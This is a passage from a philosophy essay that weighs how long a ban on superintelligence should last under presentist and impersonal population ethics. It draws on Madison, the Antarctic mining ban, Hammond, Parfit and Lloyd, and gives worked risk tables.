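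By this accounting, the founders of a ban are entitled to ask a lot of later generations. Preventing a launch that would almost certainly kill everyone is like repelling a conquest, and decades of safety research are an improvement that later people inherit. But in the case where the risk falls to 5% in year 80, keeping the ban in force afterwards gives later people no benefit to offset the 1,290 years each of them loses. Under Madison's rule, the ban would be justified until year 80 but not permanently.

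Madison's objections to letting ordinary laws expire were practical. If property laws expired, most property rights would lapse with them unless the legislature acted in time, and people would fight over what should replace the laws. Property would lose value as the expiry date approached. A ban on superintelligence could cause similar trouble in the years before it expired. Companies might stockpile chips and recruit engineers, and governments that distrusted each other might prepare for a race to build it.

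A missed renewal could also be fatal. If each of the two renewals needed before year 80 had a 10% chance of failing through deadlock or neglect, the ban would have a 19% chance of lapsing while a launch still carried a 99% risk. Jefferson worried that bad laws would survive because repeal is difficult, but the same obstacles can stop a legislature from renewing a good one.

Madison's alternative was tacit assent, meaning that people consent to an established law if they do not openly object to it. He argued that society could hardly do without this idea, because majority rule itself rests on an original agreement. Unless young people tacitly accepted that agreement on reaching adulthood, they would have to consent to it expressly before any majority decision could bind them. People born under a repealable ban might plausibly assent this way by leaving it in place. Silence under an unrepealable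 ban would be much weaker evidence of assent, because objecting could not change anything.

Even so, Madison said he would be glad to see the United States adopt the principle as a "salutary curb on the living generation", to stop it from imposing unjust or unnecessary burdens on its successors.

It is unclear whose rights the founders of a permanent ban would violate. Campos, in *The Rights of Future Persons Under Attack*, points out that when a duty to a future person applies, that person does not exist, and by the time she does, the people who had the duty may be dead. He argues that the only defensible view ties rights to people who exist at the time. On this view, a woman born in year 40 would have no claim against the dead founders, but she might have one against the living officials who still enforce the ban. If the founders had made the ban irreversible through a mechanism that needed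 no officials, she would have no one to bring a claim against.

### Dates, reviews and conditions

A ban can include an expiry date, scheduled reviews, or conditions for lifting it. These clauses differ most when nobody acts. A ban with an expiry date ends unless people renew it, whereas a ban with scheduled reviews continues if a review is inconclusive. An expiry date therefore suits a danger that people expect to pass soon, and reviews suit one whose duration they can't predict, at least if ending the ban too early would be worse than keeping it too long. But frequent reviews make it easy to keep postponing superintelligence by a few years at a time.

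Making the end of a ban depend on a condition rather than a fixed date allows its length to change with new information. Bostrom thinks that regulation permitting superintelligence only once it met safety standards might be better in theory than an outright ban, but he doubts that anyone could specify sensible criteria precisely enough in practice.

Even a precise condition can turn out worse than a fixed date. Suppose the first population in the slipping example can choose between launching in year 25 and launching when the risk reaches 62%. It expects the risk to reach 62% in year 25, so the two options look equivalent. If safety research then reduces the risk by only 0.5% a year instead of 1%, the risk does not reach 62% until about year 51. The fixed date gives members of the first population 304 expected years each, and the condition gives them only about 230. Had they known progress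 would be this slow, they would have launched even earlier, around year 18, because waiting reduced the risk so little. If research instead proceeds at the expected rate but the initial risk turns out to have been 95%, the condition does better, with 281 years against 273. A clause that used both the level of risk and its rate of decline would avoid the worst errors, but it would be harder to write and easier to dispute.

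A condition set at 62% also imposes its founders' preferences on a later population that would accept only 52%. Campos distinguishes future people's interests as others judge them now from the interests those people have once they exist. Founders who write a numerical threshold into a treaty can go by only the first. They could leave the number to each review, but then they would lose the control that made the condition attractive to them.

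### The Antarctic mining ban

The prohibition on mining in Antarctica is a real ban meant to outlast the people who agreed to it. According to the Australian Antarctic Program's *The Madrid Protocol*, governments adopted a convention in June 1988 that assumed mining might be compatible with protecting the environment. Less than a year later, the Australian prime minister Bob Hawke refused to sign it and called for a prohibition, and France soon joined him. Governments adopted the ban as part of the Madrid Protocol in October 1991, and the protocol came into force in January 1998.

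The ban on mining in Antarctica has no end date, though many people believe it expires in 2048. Until then, removing it would require the unanimous agreement of the Consultative Parties, the states that take part in governing Antarctica. After that, any one of them may call a review conference, but the *1991 Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty* (Centre for International Law, 1991) makes even this route difficult. A majority of the parties must adopt any change, including three-quarters of the states that were Consultative Parties in 1991. Three-quarters of the current Consultative Parties must then ratify it, including every one of those from 1991. A proposal to lift the ban must also include a binding legal regime for deciding whether mining is acceptable, and on what terms.

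The protocol thus schedules a late review, sets a condition for lifting the ban, and leaves the ban in place if nobody acts. By Jefferson's standard, the review comes far too late. If people lived to exactly 80 and were spread evenly over all ages, about 85% of the adults alive in 1998 would be dead by 2048.

The protocol does allow parties to leave if a change is blocked. If a review conference adopts a change and it has not come into force within three years, any party may give notice and leave two years later. One of the 1991 states could therefore block a change by refusing to ratify it, but it could not hold the others to the ban indefinitely. MIRI's draft treaty is stricter, since withdrawal would not free a state from the ban. A similar right to leave a ban on superintelligence would be far more dangerous, because one departing state could launch a superintelligence and so decide for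 everyone.

Governments have repeatedly endorsed the mining ban, including in a declaration on its 25th anniversary in 2016. Daily Maverick's *45th Antarctic Treaty Consultative Meeting* reports that a later declaration, made in Helsinki, warned against the myth that the ban expires in 2048, but adds that the ban could still come under pressure once reviews become possible. This record is only modest evidence that a ban on superintelligence could last as long. The mining ban has not yet reached its first possible review, and hardly anyone's life depends on Antarctic minerals, so the living give up little by keeping it. A later generation that allowed mining and regretted it could at least stop the mines, though it could not undo all the damage.

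## Do the successive verdicts approach the impersonal one?

Successive presentist verdicts often come close to the impersonal one on whether the ban should ever end. They also move towards the impersonal answer on how much risk is acceptable in a launch, but stop far short of it. A presentist who reviews the ban in year 40 counts people whom the founders ignored, and one who reviews it in year 80 counts people whom both the founders and the year-40 reviewer ignored. Over a few centuries, the verdicts together cover everyone who lives under the ban, all of whom the impersonal view counted from the start.

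### Ending the ban at all

Founders may make a ban permanent for a trivial advantage, but their successors will object once some of them expect to be alive when a launch becomes safe. A permanent ban is also wrong on the impersonal view, provided that superintelligence would give humanity a much longer or better future than it could have otherwise. The successors are still presentists, however, and object because they want centuries of life for themselves and their contemporaries.

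The successive verdicts can differ from the impersonal one if the launch risk never falls. Suppose that it stays at 99%, and that other catastrophes have a 0.1% chance of ending humanity each year (an invented figure). Every generation of presentists keeps the ban, because a launch offers each person 14 expected years and the ban offers about 40. Humanity can expect to last about 1,000 years under the ban. A launch offers a 1% chance of, say, a billion years, or ten million expected years. Launching is therefore better on an impersonal view that simply adds up years, although it would almost certainly kill everyone.

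That recommendation depends on research making no progress. A year's delay loses 0.1% of a 1% chance, or one part in 100,000. If research cut the launch risk by even a few thousandths of a percent a year, waiting would be better on the impersonal view.

### How much risk each view accepts

In a footnote on earlier research, Bostrom summarises a simple model of this choice. Delay exposes humanity to other dangers, and the best time to launch is when the proportional gain in safety no longer exceeds that background risk. The same reasoning gives a rough formula for any view. Let d be the fraction of what the view values that a year's delay loses. Waiting increases the chance of a successful launch, 1 − p, by rp a year, so it is worthwhile as long as rp > d(1 − p). The acceptable risk is therefore about

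p* = d / (d + r).

The formula leaves out the value of the years before the launch, which is small compared with what follows a success.

For presentists in a steady population of people who live to 80, d is the yearly death rate, 1/80. The impersonal view also counts those deaths as bad, but they don't reduce the number of people who will benefit from a launch, because others are born in the meantime. On this view, delay puts the whole future at risk, so d is roughly the yearly risk that some other catastrophe ends humanity. Each year of delay also shortens a long future slightly, but "Astronomical Waste" showed that this loss is small compared with the benefit of reducing existential risk.

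With a catastrophe risk of 0.1% a year and a launch risk that falls 10% a year, a launch risk of about 0.9% is acceptable on the impersonal view. Successive presentists accept about 10% (10.6% by the rough formula and 10.0% by the fuller one from the 80-year example). The table compares launch dates in the two cases from the 80-year example.

| Whose verdict decides | Risk starts at 50% and falls 10% a year | Risk starts at 80% and falls 1% a year |
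|---|---|---|
| The founders, if they can bind their successors | Year 14, at a risk of 12% | Year 25, at a risk of 62% |
| Successive presentists | Year 15, at a risk of 10% | Year 42, at a risk of 52% |
| The impersonal view | Year 38, at a risk of 0.9% | Year 217, at a risk of 9% |

In both cases, population renewal moves the launch less than a tenth of the way from the founders' date to the impersonal one. Births keep the death rate among the living from rising above 1/80, but they don't lower it. Each new generation of presentists again counts its own members' deaths during the wait as a loss that later births can't offset.

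Longer lives would do more than new generations to close the gap. If people lived to 800, only one in 800 would die each year, and presentists would accept a risk of about 1.2%, assuming a launch still offered them lives many times longer than that. If it offered only 1,400 years, they would have less to gain and would accept about 0.5%. A catastrophe that ended humanity would also kill the living, and adding its 0.1% yearly risk to their death rate raises the 1.2% to 2.1%. As ordinary deaths became rarer still, that figure would fall toward the impersonal view's 0.9%.

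Bostrom reaches a similar conclusion in a reply on the forum. He thinks the person-affecting perspective would favour a much slower and more cautious pace if people could become safe both individually and collectively. He suggests longevity medicine as a good way to lengthen the best wait, and cryonics (preserving people at very low temperatures in the hope of reviving them) as another. He also mentions that a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could be devastating for the living even if humanity eventually recovered. Such dangers would keep the two views from agreeing, because such a disaster raises d for a presentist but hardly changes it for the impersonal view.

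The comparison is sensitive to the invented figure for other catastrophes. If other catastrophes had a 1% chance of ending humanity each year, someone who takes the impersonal view would accept a launch risk of 8.7%. Presentists would accept about 17.6%, because waiting would be more dangerous for them too.

### What consistency requires

A presentist might still have to count future people to be consistent. Presentists already accept that everyone counts once alive. If a moral view should also be consistent over time, and people born before the next review will change the ranking once they count, then a presentist can avoid the reversal only by counting them now.

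In the earlier example of a reversed verdict, the people alive in 2030 do better with a launch in 2060. By 2060, three billion more people have been born, and a presentist who counts them too prefers to wait until 2110. A presentist who had already counted those three billion in 2030 would have preferred 2110 then. Both plans keep the ban until 2060, so these people will be born whichever plan governments choose.

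The argument does not extend to anyone born after 2060. Two plans are identical until the day they diverge, and after that day at most one of them is still possible. To avoid a reversal, a presentist needs only to agree in advance with the verdict on that day, which counts the people alive then. Consider a girl who would be born in 2070 if the ban continued. If governments launch in 2060 and the launch kills everyone, she never exists, so a presentist never counts her. If they wait, a presentist counts her from 2070, but by then nobody can choose a launch in 2060, so counting her cannot reverse the ranking of the two plans.

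Making the verdicts consistent therefore means counting people who will exist anyway, but not people who would never exist if humanity went extinct. On the impersonal view, the loss of those people is the main reason to accept a risk of no more than 0.9%.

Even this limited amendment can leave presentism without a best plan. Suppose governments could also have launched in 2030, at a risk of 90%. The table gives expected years of life in billions.

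| Plan | Years from 2030, for people alive in 2030 | Years from 2060, for people alive in 2060 |
|---|---|---|
| Launch in 2030 | 1,120 | No longer possible |
| Launch in 2060 | 2,295 | 3,360 |
| Launch in 2110 | 320 | 4,265 |

For the people alive in 2030, a launch in 2060 is best, one in 2030 is second best, and one in 2110 is worst. But the amended presentist must compare 2060 with 2110 by the interests of everyone alive in 2060, and so ranks 2110 above 2060. Each plan is then worse than one of the others. Founders who can't bind their successors would expect the ban to last until 2110, so they would launch in 2030 despite the 90% risk.

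The presentist could break the circle by counting the three billion in every comparison, including the one between 2030 and 2110. The order would then be 2110, 2060, 2030. But those three billion would never be born if a launch in 2030 killed everyone. Anyone who wants a single ranking of all the plans, and not just to avoid reversals, therefore has a reason to count some people whom extinction would keep from being born.

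### From consistent choices to classical utilitarianism

The economist Peter Hammond drew a much larger conclusion from consistency. In *Consequentialist demographic norms and parenting rights* (1988), he derived classical utilitarianism, which adds up everyone's welfare, for choices that affect how many people will live. His assumptions were consistent choice, a form of ethical liberalism, a weak continuity condition and the ethical irrelevance of distant ancestors.

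Hammond (1992), in *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics*, explains the reasoning in more detail. He represents a problem as a decision tree, whose branches stand for choices and chance events and whose endpoints have consequences. An ethical theory must give recommendations for every finite tree. Its recommendation at a later choice must be the same whether one treats that choice as part of the whole tree or as a new problem. Only consequences, not the shape of the tree, may affect its recommendations.

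Together these conditions imply that the theory's choices reveal a preference ordering, which rules out circles like the one above. Ordinary presentism violates the consistency condition. Suppose a decision in 2030 settles what medical care a woman born in 2040 will get in 2060, and affects no one else. A presentist finds every option acceptable in 2030, but not in 2060, when she is alive. The amended version avoids that reversal, but its verdicts depend on the shape of the decision tree, because who counts in a comparison depends on when the plans diverge.

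The remaining assumptions concern individuals. A decision that affects only one person must follow that person's welfare, which Hammond defines as whatever ought to guide such decisions. Only each person's own prospects matter, not how one person's risks are correlated with another's. With a continuity condition, these assumptions imply that society should maximise the expected sum of everyone's welfare. Any decision is acceptable on behalf of people who never exist, so their welfare is the same whatever happens, and Hammond sets it at zero.

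This counts every possible person, but it doesn't settle how much is lost if they never live. The zero level is the welfare at which adding a person to the world becomes desirable, and for Hammond, what counts as welfare is still an ethical question. If the zero level were as high as the welfare of a good 80-year life, preventing such lives would be no loss. Extinction would still be a great loss if people after a successful launch had much better lives than that.

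Hammond's assumption about correlation also helps show what presentism leaves out at every review. A launch with a 50% chance of killing everyone gives each living person the same prospects as a launch that is certain to kill a randomly chosen half of them. The two launches are equally good in expected years of life if only the living count, but the launch that certainly kills half is much better if possible people count too, because the survivors can have descendants.

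A commenter on the forum version of Bostrom's paper makes this comparison with a risk of 97%, citing a footnote in which Bostrom allows the launch risk to be read as the expected fraction of people killed. The commenter thinks almost everyone would be horrified by a plan to kill 97% of people so that the rest could live for centuries, and that anyone with even slight concern for future generations should find a 97% risk of killing everyone worse. Bostrom does not claim that a 97% risk is acceptable. He replies that deliberately killing a random part of the population may be wrong for other reasons, and that it would leave people with very unequal lives. These are good reasons to treat the two cases differently, but they are objections to killing part of the population, while concern for later generations is a reason against risking everyone.

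Classical utilitarianism has its own problem, the repugnant conclusion that a large enough population of poor people could be better than a smaller, richer one. In the 1988 paper, Hammond says one could avoid this by denying that people's interests extend to the circumstances of their birth. He prefers to recognise that potential parents have legitimate interests in the size of their families. The choice between these remedies matters a great deal in judging a ban, because if no one has an interest in being born, extinction is no loss to the people who would never be born because of it.

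### Leaving out the dead

Every review of a ban drops the people who have died since the last one. Blackorby, Donaldson and Bossert (1995), in *Intertemporal Population Ethics*, ask which moral views allow this. They compare histories in which the number of people, their birth dates, the lengths of their lives and their lifetime welfare can all differ. Their main axiom, independence of the utilities of the dead, requires that how well the dead lived should not affect the ranking of what can still happen. They show that this leads to critical-level generalised utilitarianism, which values a history at

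Σ [g(uᵢ) − g(c)],

summed over everyone who ever lives. Here uᵢ is a person's lifetime welfare, and c is the critical level that a new life must exceed to make the world better. The function g rises with welfare and can give extra weight to the worse off. Setting c at zero and leaving out g gives the total view, which simply adds up everyone's welfare. The result also rules out discounting welfare merely because it comes later.

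With a sum of this kind, later reviewers can ignore the founders' welfare once the founders are dead, because it adds the same amount to every remaining plan. If histories are ranked by average welfare instead, people in 2110 might have to find out how well everyone lived before the ban to decide whether a larger population would be an improvement.

The past still matters for people who are alive, because the years they have already lived are part of their lifetime welfare. The working-paper version, *Intertemporal Population Ethics* (1995), holds that history must matter to some extent for a principle to be ethically acceptable. The average view ignores history when it is applied to one moment at a time. It would then recommend painlessly killing someone of below-average welfare if nobody else were affected, because this would raise the average among those who remain. When the average covers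 whole lives, someone who is killed has a shorter life but still counts in the average.

None of this proves that a presentist must count the unborn, because the theorem ranks complete histories and so includes everyone who will ever live from the start. *Birth-date dependent population ethics* (1997), by the same economists, Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson, keeps the axiom about the dead but weakens another, the strong Pareto principle, so that a person's date of birth can matter. Strong Pareto compares two histories with the same people by how well each person's life goes. It therefore counts a gain for someone born in 2090 as an improvement if nobody loses, which a presentist in 2030 denies. A ranking can thus disregard the dead and still treat later people differently from earlier ones.

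Work on successive governments supports the same distinction. Ekeland and Lazrak say the inconsistency in their model arises because governments look only forward and cannot take account of the preferences of people who have died. Of the model's many possible outcomes, they choose one that successive governments would have no reason to renegotiate. As the rate at which governments discount later generations falls to zero, that outcome approaches the golden rule, the stock of capital that sustains the highest level of consumption. The governments approach this ideal because each gives more weight to the unborn, and a longer succession of governments with the old discount rate would not reach it.

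### Adding up the verdicts

If no single presentist reaches the impersonal verdict, we could combine all of their verdicts by adding up the years of life a plan offers the people alive at each yearly review, from now until humanity ends. If a launch kills everyone, later reviews add nothing to the total, so the total reflects the loss of future generations. When the future at stake is very long, judging plans by this total allows about the same launch risk as the impersonal view.

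The sum of the verdicts doesn't agree with the total view about what kind of future is best, however. A person's first year of life is ahead of her at only one review, the one at her birth. Her seventieth year is ahead of her at 70 reviews, so it enters the sum 70 times. In general, the nth year of a life counts n times. A life of 80 years therefore contributes 1 + 2 + … + 80 = 3,240, and a life of 1,400 years contributes 980,700. The longer life is 17.5 times as long but counts about 303 times as much.

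This can reverse the choice between two populations. Suppose one has eight billion people who live to 80 and the other has one billion who live to 1,400, with ages evenly spread in both. On the total view, the larger population is better if all years are equally good, because its members together live eight billion years of life each calendar year, compared with one billion in the smaller. At each review, however, members of the larger population have an average of 40 years left, or 320 billion in all, while members of the smaller have an average of 700, or 700 billion in all. The sum of the verdicts therefore favours the smaller population.

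To recover the total view, one would have to count each person at only one review, the first for people alive now and the first after their birth for everyone else. Each remaining year of life would then count exactly once. Calvo and Obstfeld's remedy, which values each life from its date of birth, has a similar effect. But at most reviews, counting each person only once would leave out nearly everyone alive, which is the opposite of presentism. Adding up the verdicts also means including reviews that will take place only if humanity survives, so the calculation already gives weight to people who may never exist.

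### Caring about descendants

Many of the people a presentist counts want their descendants to do well. Three well-known ideas are meant to extend such concern into the distant future.

The philosopher John Passmore described a chain of love in which people love their children and grandchildren, who will love their own in turn. Each generation can therefore look after the next without having to love strangers centuries away. The chain gives people much more reason to protect descendants who will exist than to make sure that there are any. If a launch kills everyone, the living lose the children they love, but a presentist has already counted those children, and nobody yet loves the great-grandchildren who will never be born.

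The economist Richard Howarth instead proposed a chain of obligation, in which parents owe their children decent opportunities, including the means to provide the same for children of their own. The duty to the next generation therefore includes an indirect duty to all later ones, and it doesn't depend on how strongly anyone feels. But the duty exists only if there is a next generation. A couple who have no children don't violate it, and a superintelligence launch that killed everyone would leave no later generation with an unmet claim.

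In the economist Robert Barro's model of family dynasties, parents' welfare depends partly on their children's welfare, which in turn depends on that of the grandchildren. The weights multiply down the generations, so if each generation gives the next half the weight it gives itself, great-grandchildren get an eighth and the tenth generation of descendants gets less than a thousandth.

Even so, dynastic concern could narrow the gap considerably. In the steady 80-year population, one person in 80 dies each year and a child takes that person's place. If the living give each of those children a weight b, they lose only (1 − b)/80 of what they value for each year of delay. With b at one half and a launch risk that falls 10% a year, the rough formula gives an acceptable risk of 5.6% instead of 10.6%. With b at nine-tenths, it gives 1.2%, the same as if lives were ten times as long. The gap narrows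 in this way only if the living regard a new child as a replacement for someone who has died, and so want future children to exist. The calculation also leaves out people who have no children and do not care about anyone else's.

Caring more about nearer generations might even justify discounting the welfare of later ones. Mogensen (2019), in *‘The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿’?*, calls this discounting for kinship. He defends it against Parfit's objections and argues that its apparent limitations largely disappear when the question is how a society should discount. If he is right, special concern for descendants could justify lasting unequal weights between generations rather than lead to the equal weights of the impersonal view.

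Unequal weights can also cause new inconsistencies. Suppose people give themselves a weight of 1, their children 0.5 and their grandchildren 0.4, so they plan to treat their children and grandchildren almost equally. When the children take over, they give themselves twice the weight they give their own children and abandon the plan, as the man in the earlier example abandoned his longer holiday.

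How much living people care whether humanity has a future is an empirical question, and commenters on Bostrom's paper disagree about it. One commenter is confident that nearly all politicians, if asked, would call it catastrophic if everyone became infertile but otherwise lived happily until death. This commenter also cites rules on nuclear waste and climate change that look many decades ahead. Another points to falling birth rates and to a survey by Schubert and colleagues, in which people asked in the simplest way did not find human extinction uniquely bad. Bostrom adds that governments may on balance take resources from later generations by leaving them so much debt.

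The infertility case is the most relevant of these because it separates wanting descendants to exist from wanting them to live well, but it is only a guess about what politicians would say. Low birth rates are weak evidence on the other side, because someone who wants no children may still want humanity to continue. Both commenters accept that most people have some concern for humanity's future, and even modest concern could change the launch date a great deal.

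### Giving up a tenth of life expectancy

The commenter who recoded Bostrom's basic model also used it to see how much difference a little altruism would make. They suppose that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations, and find the latest launch date that stays within that limit. If the launch risk starts at 20% and falls 10% a year, the living do best by launching after eight months, which gives them a life expectancy of 1,120 years each. Giving up a tenth of that leaves them with 1,008 years and moves the launch to year 11.

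The table adds other sacrifices for the same case, recalculated from Bostrom's formula.

| Share of life expectancy given up | Launch date | Launch risk | Expected years per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 months | 18.6% | 1,120 |
| 1% | Year 3.4 | 14% | 1,109 |
| 10% | Year 11 | 6% | 1,008 |
| 38% | Year 29 | 0.9% | 692 |
| 50% | Year 38 | 0.4% | 560 |

The first few years of extra waiting reduce the life expectancy of the living very little, because near the best date the gain in safety almost makes up for the extra deaths. But the living would have to give up 38% of their life expectancy, about 430 years each, to reach the impersonal view's 0.9%. In the commenter's results across Bostrom's basic table, a 10% sacrifice delays every launch by at least four years and many by 10 to 20, and a 50% sacrifice delays every launch by at least 28. The commenter acknowledges that the sacrifice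 achieves nothing when research makes no progress.

The commenter calls the method crude and uses it only to test how far Bostrom's results depend on a purely person-affecting view. If successive generations followed it as a rule, they would never launch, and their sacrifices would deprive the generations they were meant to help. In year 11 the risk is about 6%, and launching immediately would be best for the people then alive. If they too gave up a tenth of their life expectancy for future generations, they would wait another five and a half years. The next group to review the decision would wait about five more, and even when the risk had fallen almost to zero, each group would add more than four.

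A fixed value for humanity's survival avoids this. Suppose that at every review, each living person values a successful launch, for the sake of later generations, as much as 3,500 more years of her own life. The acceptable risk is then about 6.2% at every review, and the launch comes in year 11. The founders would have planned it for year 13. More than a quarter of them would be dead by then and would lose nothing more by waiting, but when planning, the founders would still give humanity's survival its full value. Everyone alive in year 11 has something to lose by waiting, so they launch two years early.

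## Does the inconsistency count against presentism?

A change of verdict does no harm if nobody has acted on the earlier one. But presentism gives its followers reason to act on each verdict while it lasts, and the resulting harms can add up.

### Paying for a treaty and paying to break it

In the earlier example, people must choose between a launch in 2060 at 70% risk and one in 2110 at 5% risk. In 2030 a presentist prefers the earlier date by 1,975 billion years of life, or about 247 years for each living person. Suppose people could fix the 2060 launch with a seemingly unbreakable treaty by giving up the equivalent of one year of life each. The presentist should favor doing so. In 2060 the presentist prefers the later date by 905 billion years, or about 113 per person, and so should favor giving up another year each to break the treaty. The launch then happens in 2110, as it would have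 without the treaty, but people have lost the equivalent of 16 billion years of life.

Founders who knew that the treaty would fail would save their money. But foresight does not prevent the waste if the outcome is uncertain. If attempts to break the treaty succeed half the time, the founders still gain about 123 years each by adopting it, and their successors still gain about 57 years by trying to break it. The waste is most embarrassing for someone who, like the official in the earlier example, holds presentism as a moral view, because that view implies she should pay both times.

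A presentist can reply that duties often depend on how people are related, which can change. A mother with one son saves for his education, and when she has a daughter, she divides the savings between them. Her duties have changed, but nobody would call her morality faulty for that.

Lloyd (2021), in *Time discounting, consistency and special obligations*, uses this kind of reasoning to defend giving distant people less weight. He holds that nearness in time always strengthens some duties, including the duty to save lives. In his main example, someone in a bunker can stop one of two missiles. One will kill the 5,000 inhabitants of a town in five days, and the other will kill the 6,000 inhabitants of another in seventy years. Many of the people he has asked would save the first town. Survey evidence is mixed. In a 2003 study by Shane Frederick, 64% said that a death from pollution in a hundred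 years was as bad as one next year, but 54% preferred saving 100 lives now and 50 in 25 years to saving 55 now and 105 later.

Lloyd's explanation starts from the events that a person can still influence. Nobody today has a duty to prevent the Second World War, because nobody can. The person in the bunker and the people of the first town will have almost the same future events to worry about, while people seventy years from now will be too late to influence many of them. Lloyd suggests that sharing this moral burden creates a special obligation, as friendship does. He admits that he does not yet know how best to define the degree of overlap between people's burdens.

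If the weight of a life fell at a constant rate with distance in time, plans would never reverse. At 3% a year, however, saving one person today would outweigh saving a billion people about 700 years from now, and Lloyd rejects any view with such a result. He therefore lets the weight level off above zero, which makes the duties time inconsistent. To use invented weights, suppose that a life counts for 1 if the danger is immediate, 0.53 if it is thirty years away, 0.38 at fifty years and 0.27 at eighty. Someone who can save either 100 people in fifty years or 150 people in eighty should plan to save the 150, whose total weight is 40.5, compared with 38 for the 100. Fifty years later she should save the 100, whose total weight is then 100, compared with 79.5 for the 150.

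To show that such a reversal can be reasonable, Lloyd imagines a perfectly moral man setting up a charitable foundation. His wife is an archaeologist, so he wants the foundation to support a museum for her discoveries. A reliable oracle tells him that she will die in several decades and that he will then marry a cancer researcher. At that point he will have a strong reason to spend the money on cancer research. For now, his obligations to his present wife give him a reason to write a charter that he can't change later. He also has reasons to stay free to change it, and Lloyd thinks he might do best to commit only part of the money this way.

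This helps a presentist less than it appears. Lloyd keeps a general duty to save people however distant they are, and the weight he gives them declines gradually with distance. Presentism gives people no weight until they exist and full weight from then on. If the second town's inhabitants are spread evenly over ages up to 80, only 750 of the 6,000 are alive today, so a presentist would save the first town even if the second had 39,000 people. The idea of a shared moral burden cannot explain a sudden change from no weight to full weight, since a child born tomorrow will share almost as much with us as one born yesterday.

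The example of the mother also counts against presentism if she plans ahead. Suppose she intends to have a second child but locks all her savings in a trust for the first, because the second does not exist yet. Most people would think this unfair, but a presentist has to approve if only the children's interests are at stake.

Lloyd's view might not even support presentist verdicts on the ban. He argues that it could favour saving one person from malaria over adding an expected 500 lives by preventing extinction, if the weight of distant lives levels off somewhat below 1/500. But if the population stayed at eight billion for a billion years after a launch, people would live about 700,000 times as many years in total as today's population would at 1,400 years each. The weight would have to level off below about 1/700,000 for the living to matter more.

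### When every generation follows the theory

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit called a theory directly collectively self-defeating if, when everyone successfully follows it, everyone achieves the aims it gives them less well than if nobody had followed it. This can happen when parents each favour their own child but could instead have given another parent's child a greater benefit.

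A postponed launch alone does not fit this description, because when the date slips from year 25 to year 42 in the 80-year example, the founders lose and people born later gain. Both groups can lose only if each can do something for the other. Suppose each founder can give up the equivalent of 10 years of life to create a fund for people not yet born. From year 25, the fund will be worth 60 years to each of the 2.5 billion people born by then, whenever the launch takes place. The table shows the average expected years per person.

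| What happens | Founders, judged in year 0 | Everyone alive in year 25, judged then |
|---|---|---|
| No fund, launch in year 42 | 346 | 542 |
| Fund, launch in year 42 | 336 | 560 |
| No fund, launch in year 25 | 385 | 532 |
| Fund, launch in year 25 | 375 | 550 |

A presentist in year 0 refuses to create the fund because its beneficiaries do not exist yet. A presentist in year 25 postpones the launch whether or not there is a fund. The founders therefore get 346 years and the later population 542, whereas a fund and an on-time launch would have given them 375 and 550. In this case presentism is self-defeating in Parfit's sense.

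The founders can prevent further delay by making the fund pay out only if the launch happens on time. The people of year 25 would then get 550 expected years by launching and at most 547 by waiting, so they would launch. The founders would gain too, so they would create the fund even if they did not care about its beneficiaries. The generations lack an enforceable bargain, but presentism does not stop them from making one. Enforcement would still be difficult, because the trustees would have to resist a living population that wanted both the money and the delay.

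Extinction complicates Parfit's test. In the earlier example, the founders launch in 2030 at 90% risk because they don't trust their successors, although a reliable plan for 2060 would have given them twice as many years. If the launch fails, they are the last generation, so there is no later generation to do better or worse by following presentism. The charge of self-defeat covers what the founders lose but leaves out the people who would have come after them. The impersonal view avoids the charge because it gives every generation the same aim.

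### Would earlier generations have gambled everything?

Oliver Habryka, in a comment on the forum version of Bostrom's paper, objects that by the same reasoning any earlier generation should have staked everything on a tiny chance of immortality. He thinks humanity would probably have died out long ago if one had done so. He compares the paper's standpoint to that of someone who wants to stay alive and does not mind killing other people to do it. This comparison is unfair in one respect, since a presentist gives every living person's interests the same weight as her own.

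Whether the historical claim is right depends on the odds that earlier generations faced. Suppose people in 1500 had an average of 30 years left and could have gained 1,400. A presentist would have accepted the gamble only if the chance of success exceeded 30/1,400, or about 2.1%. No alchemist could honestly have offered odds that good. A chance of one in a thousand would have been worth an expected 1.4 years, so a presentist would have refused it. Also, nobody in 1500 had the means to kill everyone, and a bad elixir endangered only the people who drank it.

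The answer changes if success would mean a million years of life. A one in 30,000 chance of that is worth 33 years, more than the average of 30 left in an ordinary life, so a presentist who adds up years would accept the gamble. Habryka fears this behaviour. Discounting future years at 3% prevents it, because even an endless life is then worth only about 33 years. The ordinary life is worth about 16, so the gamble would need a 47% chance of success.

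Habryka's claim about the past is therefore too strong, but a hypothetical version of it is still a serious objection to presentism. Suppose people in 1500 had owned a machine with a 5% chance of giving them all 1,400 years and a 95% chance of killing them all. Using it would have been worth 70 years each in expectation, so by presentism they should have used it. Almost certainly, nobody born since then would have existed. A presentist today can be glad that there was no such machine, but must also accept that using it would have been right. This objection does not depend on the inconsistency, because a presentist whose verdicts never changed would give the same advice.

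### Giving the unborn some weight

One repair is to count everyone who will exist no matter which plan governments choose. This stops the ranking of any two launch dates from reversing, but it can make each of three plans worse than one of the others, as in the earlier choice between 2030, 2060 and 2110.

The economist Partha Dasgupta has proposed a compromise, a generation-relative ethics in which each generation gives people who already exist more weight than people who might exist later. Suppose the founders give the three billion people who will be born by 2060 a fraction b of the weight they give the living. Counting from 2060, a launch that year is worth (2,100 + 1,260b) billion years, and a launch in 2110 is worth (125 + 4,140b) billion. The later launch is better if b is above about 0.69, so the founders agree with their successors if they give the unborn three-quarters of full weight,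 but not if they give them half. Partial weight makes reversals less common but can't rule them out, because people still count for more once they are born.

John Broome has criticised this kind of relativity. If what is good depends on which generation is judging, one generation can have good reason to make sacrifices to bring about a change, and the next can have good reason to make sacrifices to undo it. The treaty fixing a 2060 launch is an example. Dasgupta could reply, much as Lloyd does, that each generation has different responsibilities. That would explain why the verdicts differ, but it would not settle whether the official should sign the treaty in 2030.

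### Including what living people want

Jan Kulveit, another commenter on the paper, criticises its narrow account of what the living have at stake. They want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end, and they may want to live in a world they understand. A calculation based on the length and quality of life leaves these wishes out. Bostrom repeats that concern for children and concern for parents support opposite conclusions, and adds that AI could help people understand the world better. He thinks the wish that the world should not end belongs in a separate analysis of existential risk.

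That wish has a large effect on consistency. Suppose again that each living person values a successful launch, for humanity's sake, as much as 3,500 more years of her own life, and that each year other catastrophes have a 0.1% chance of ending humanity. The table shows the launch dates in the 80-year population with and without the wish.

| Case | Founders' planned date | Date when successive presentists launch |
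|---|---|---|
| Risk starts at 50% and falls 10% a year, without the wish | Year 13 | Year 15 |
| The same risk, with the wish | Year 23 | Year 24 |
| Risk starts at 80% and falls 1% a year, without the wish | Year 24 | Year 39 |
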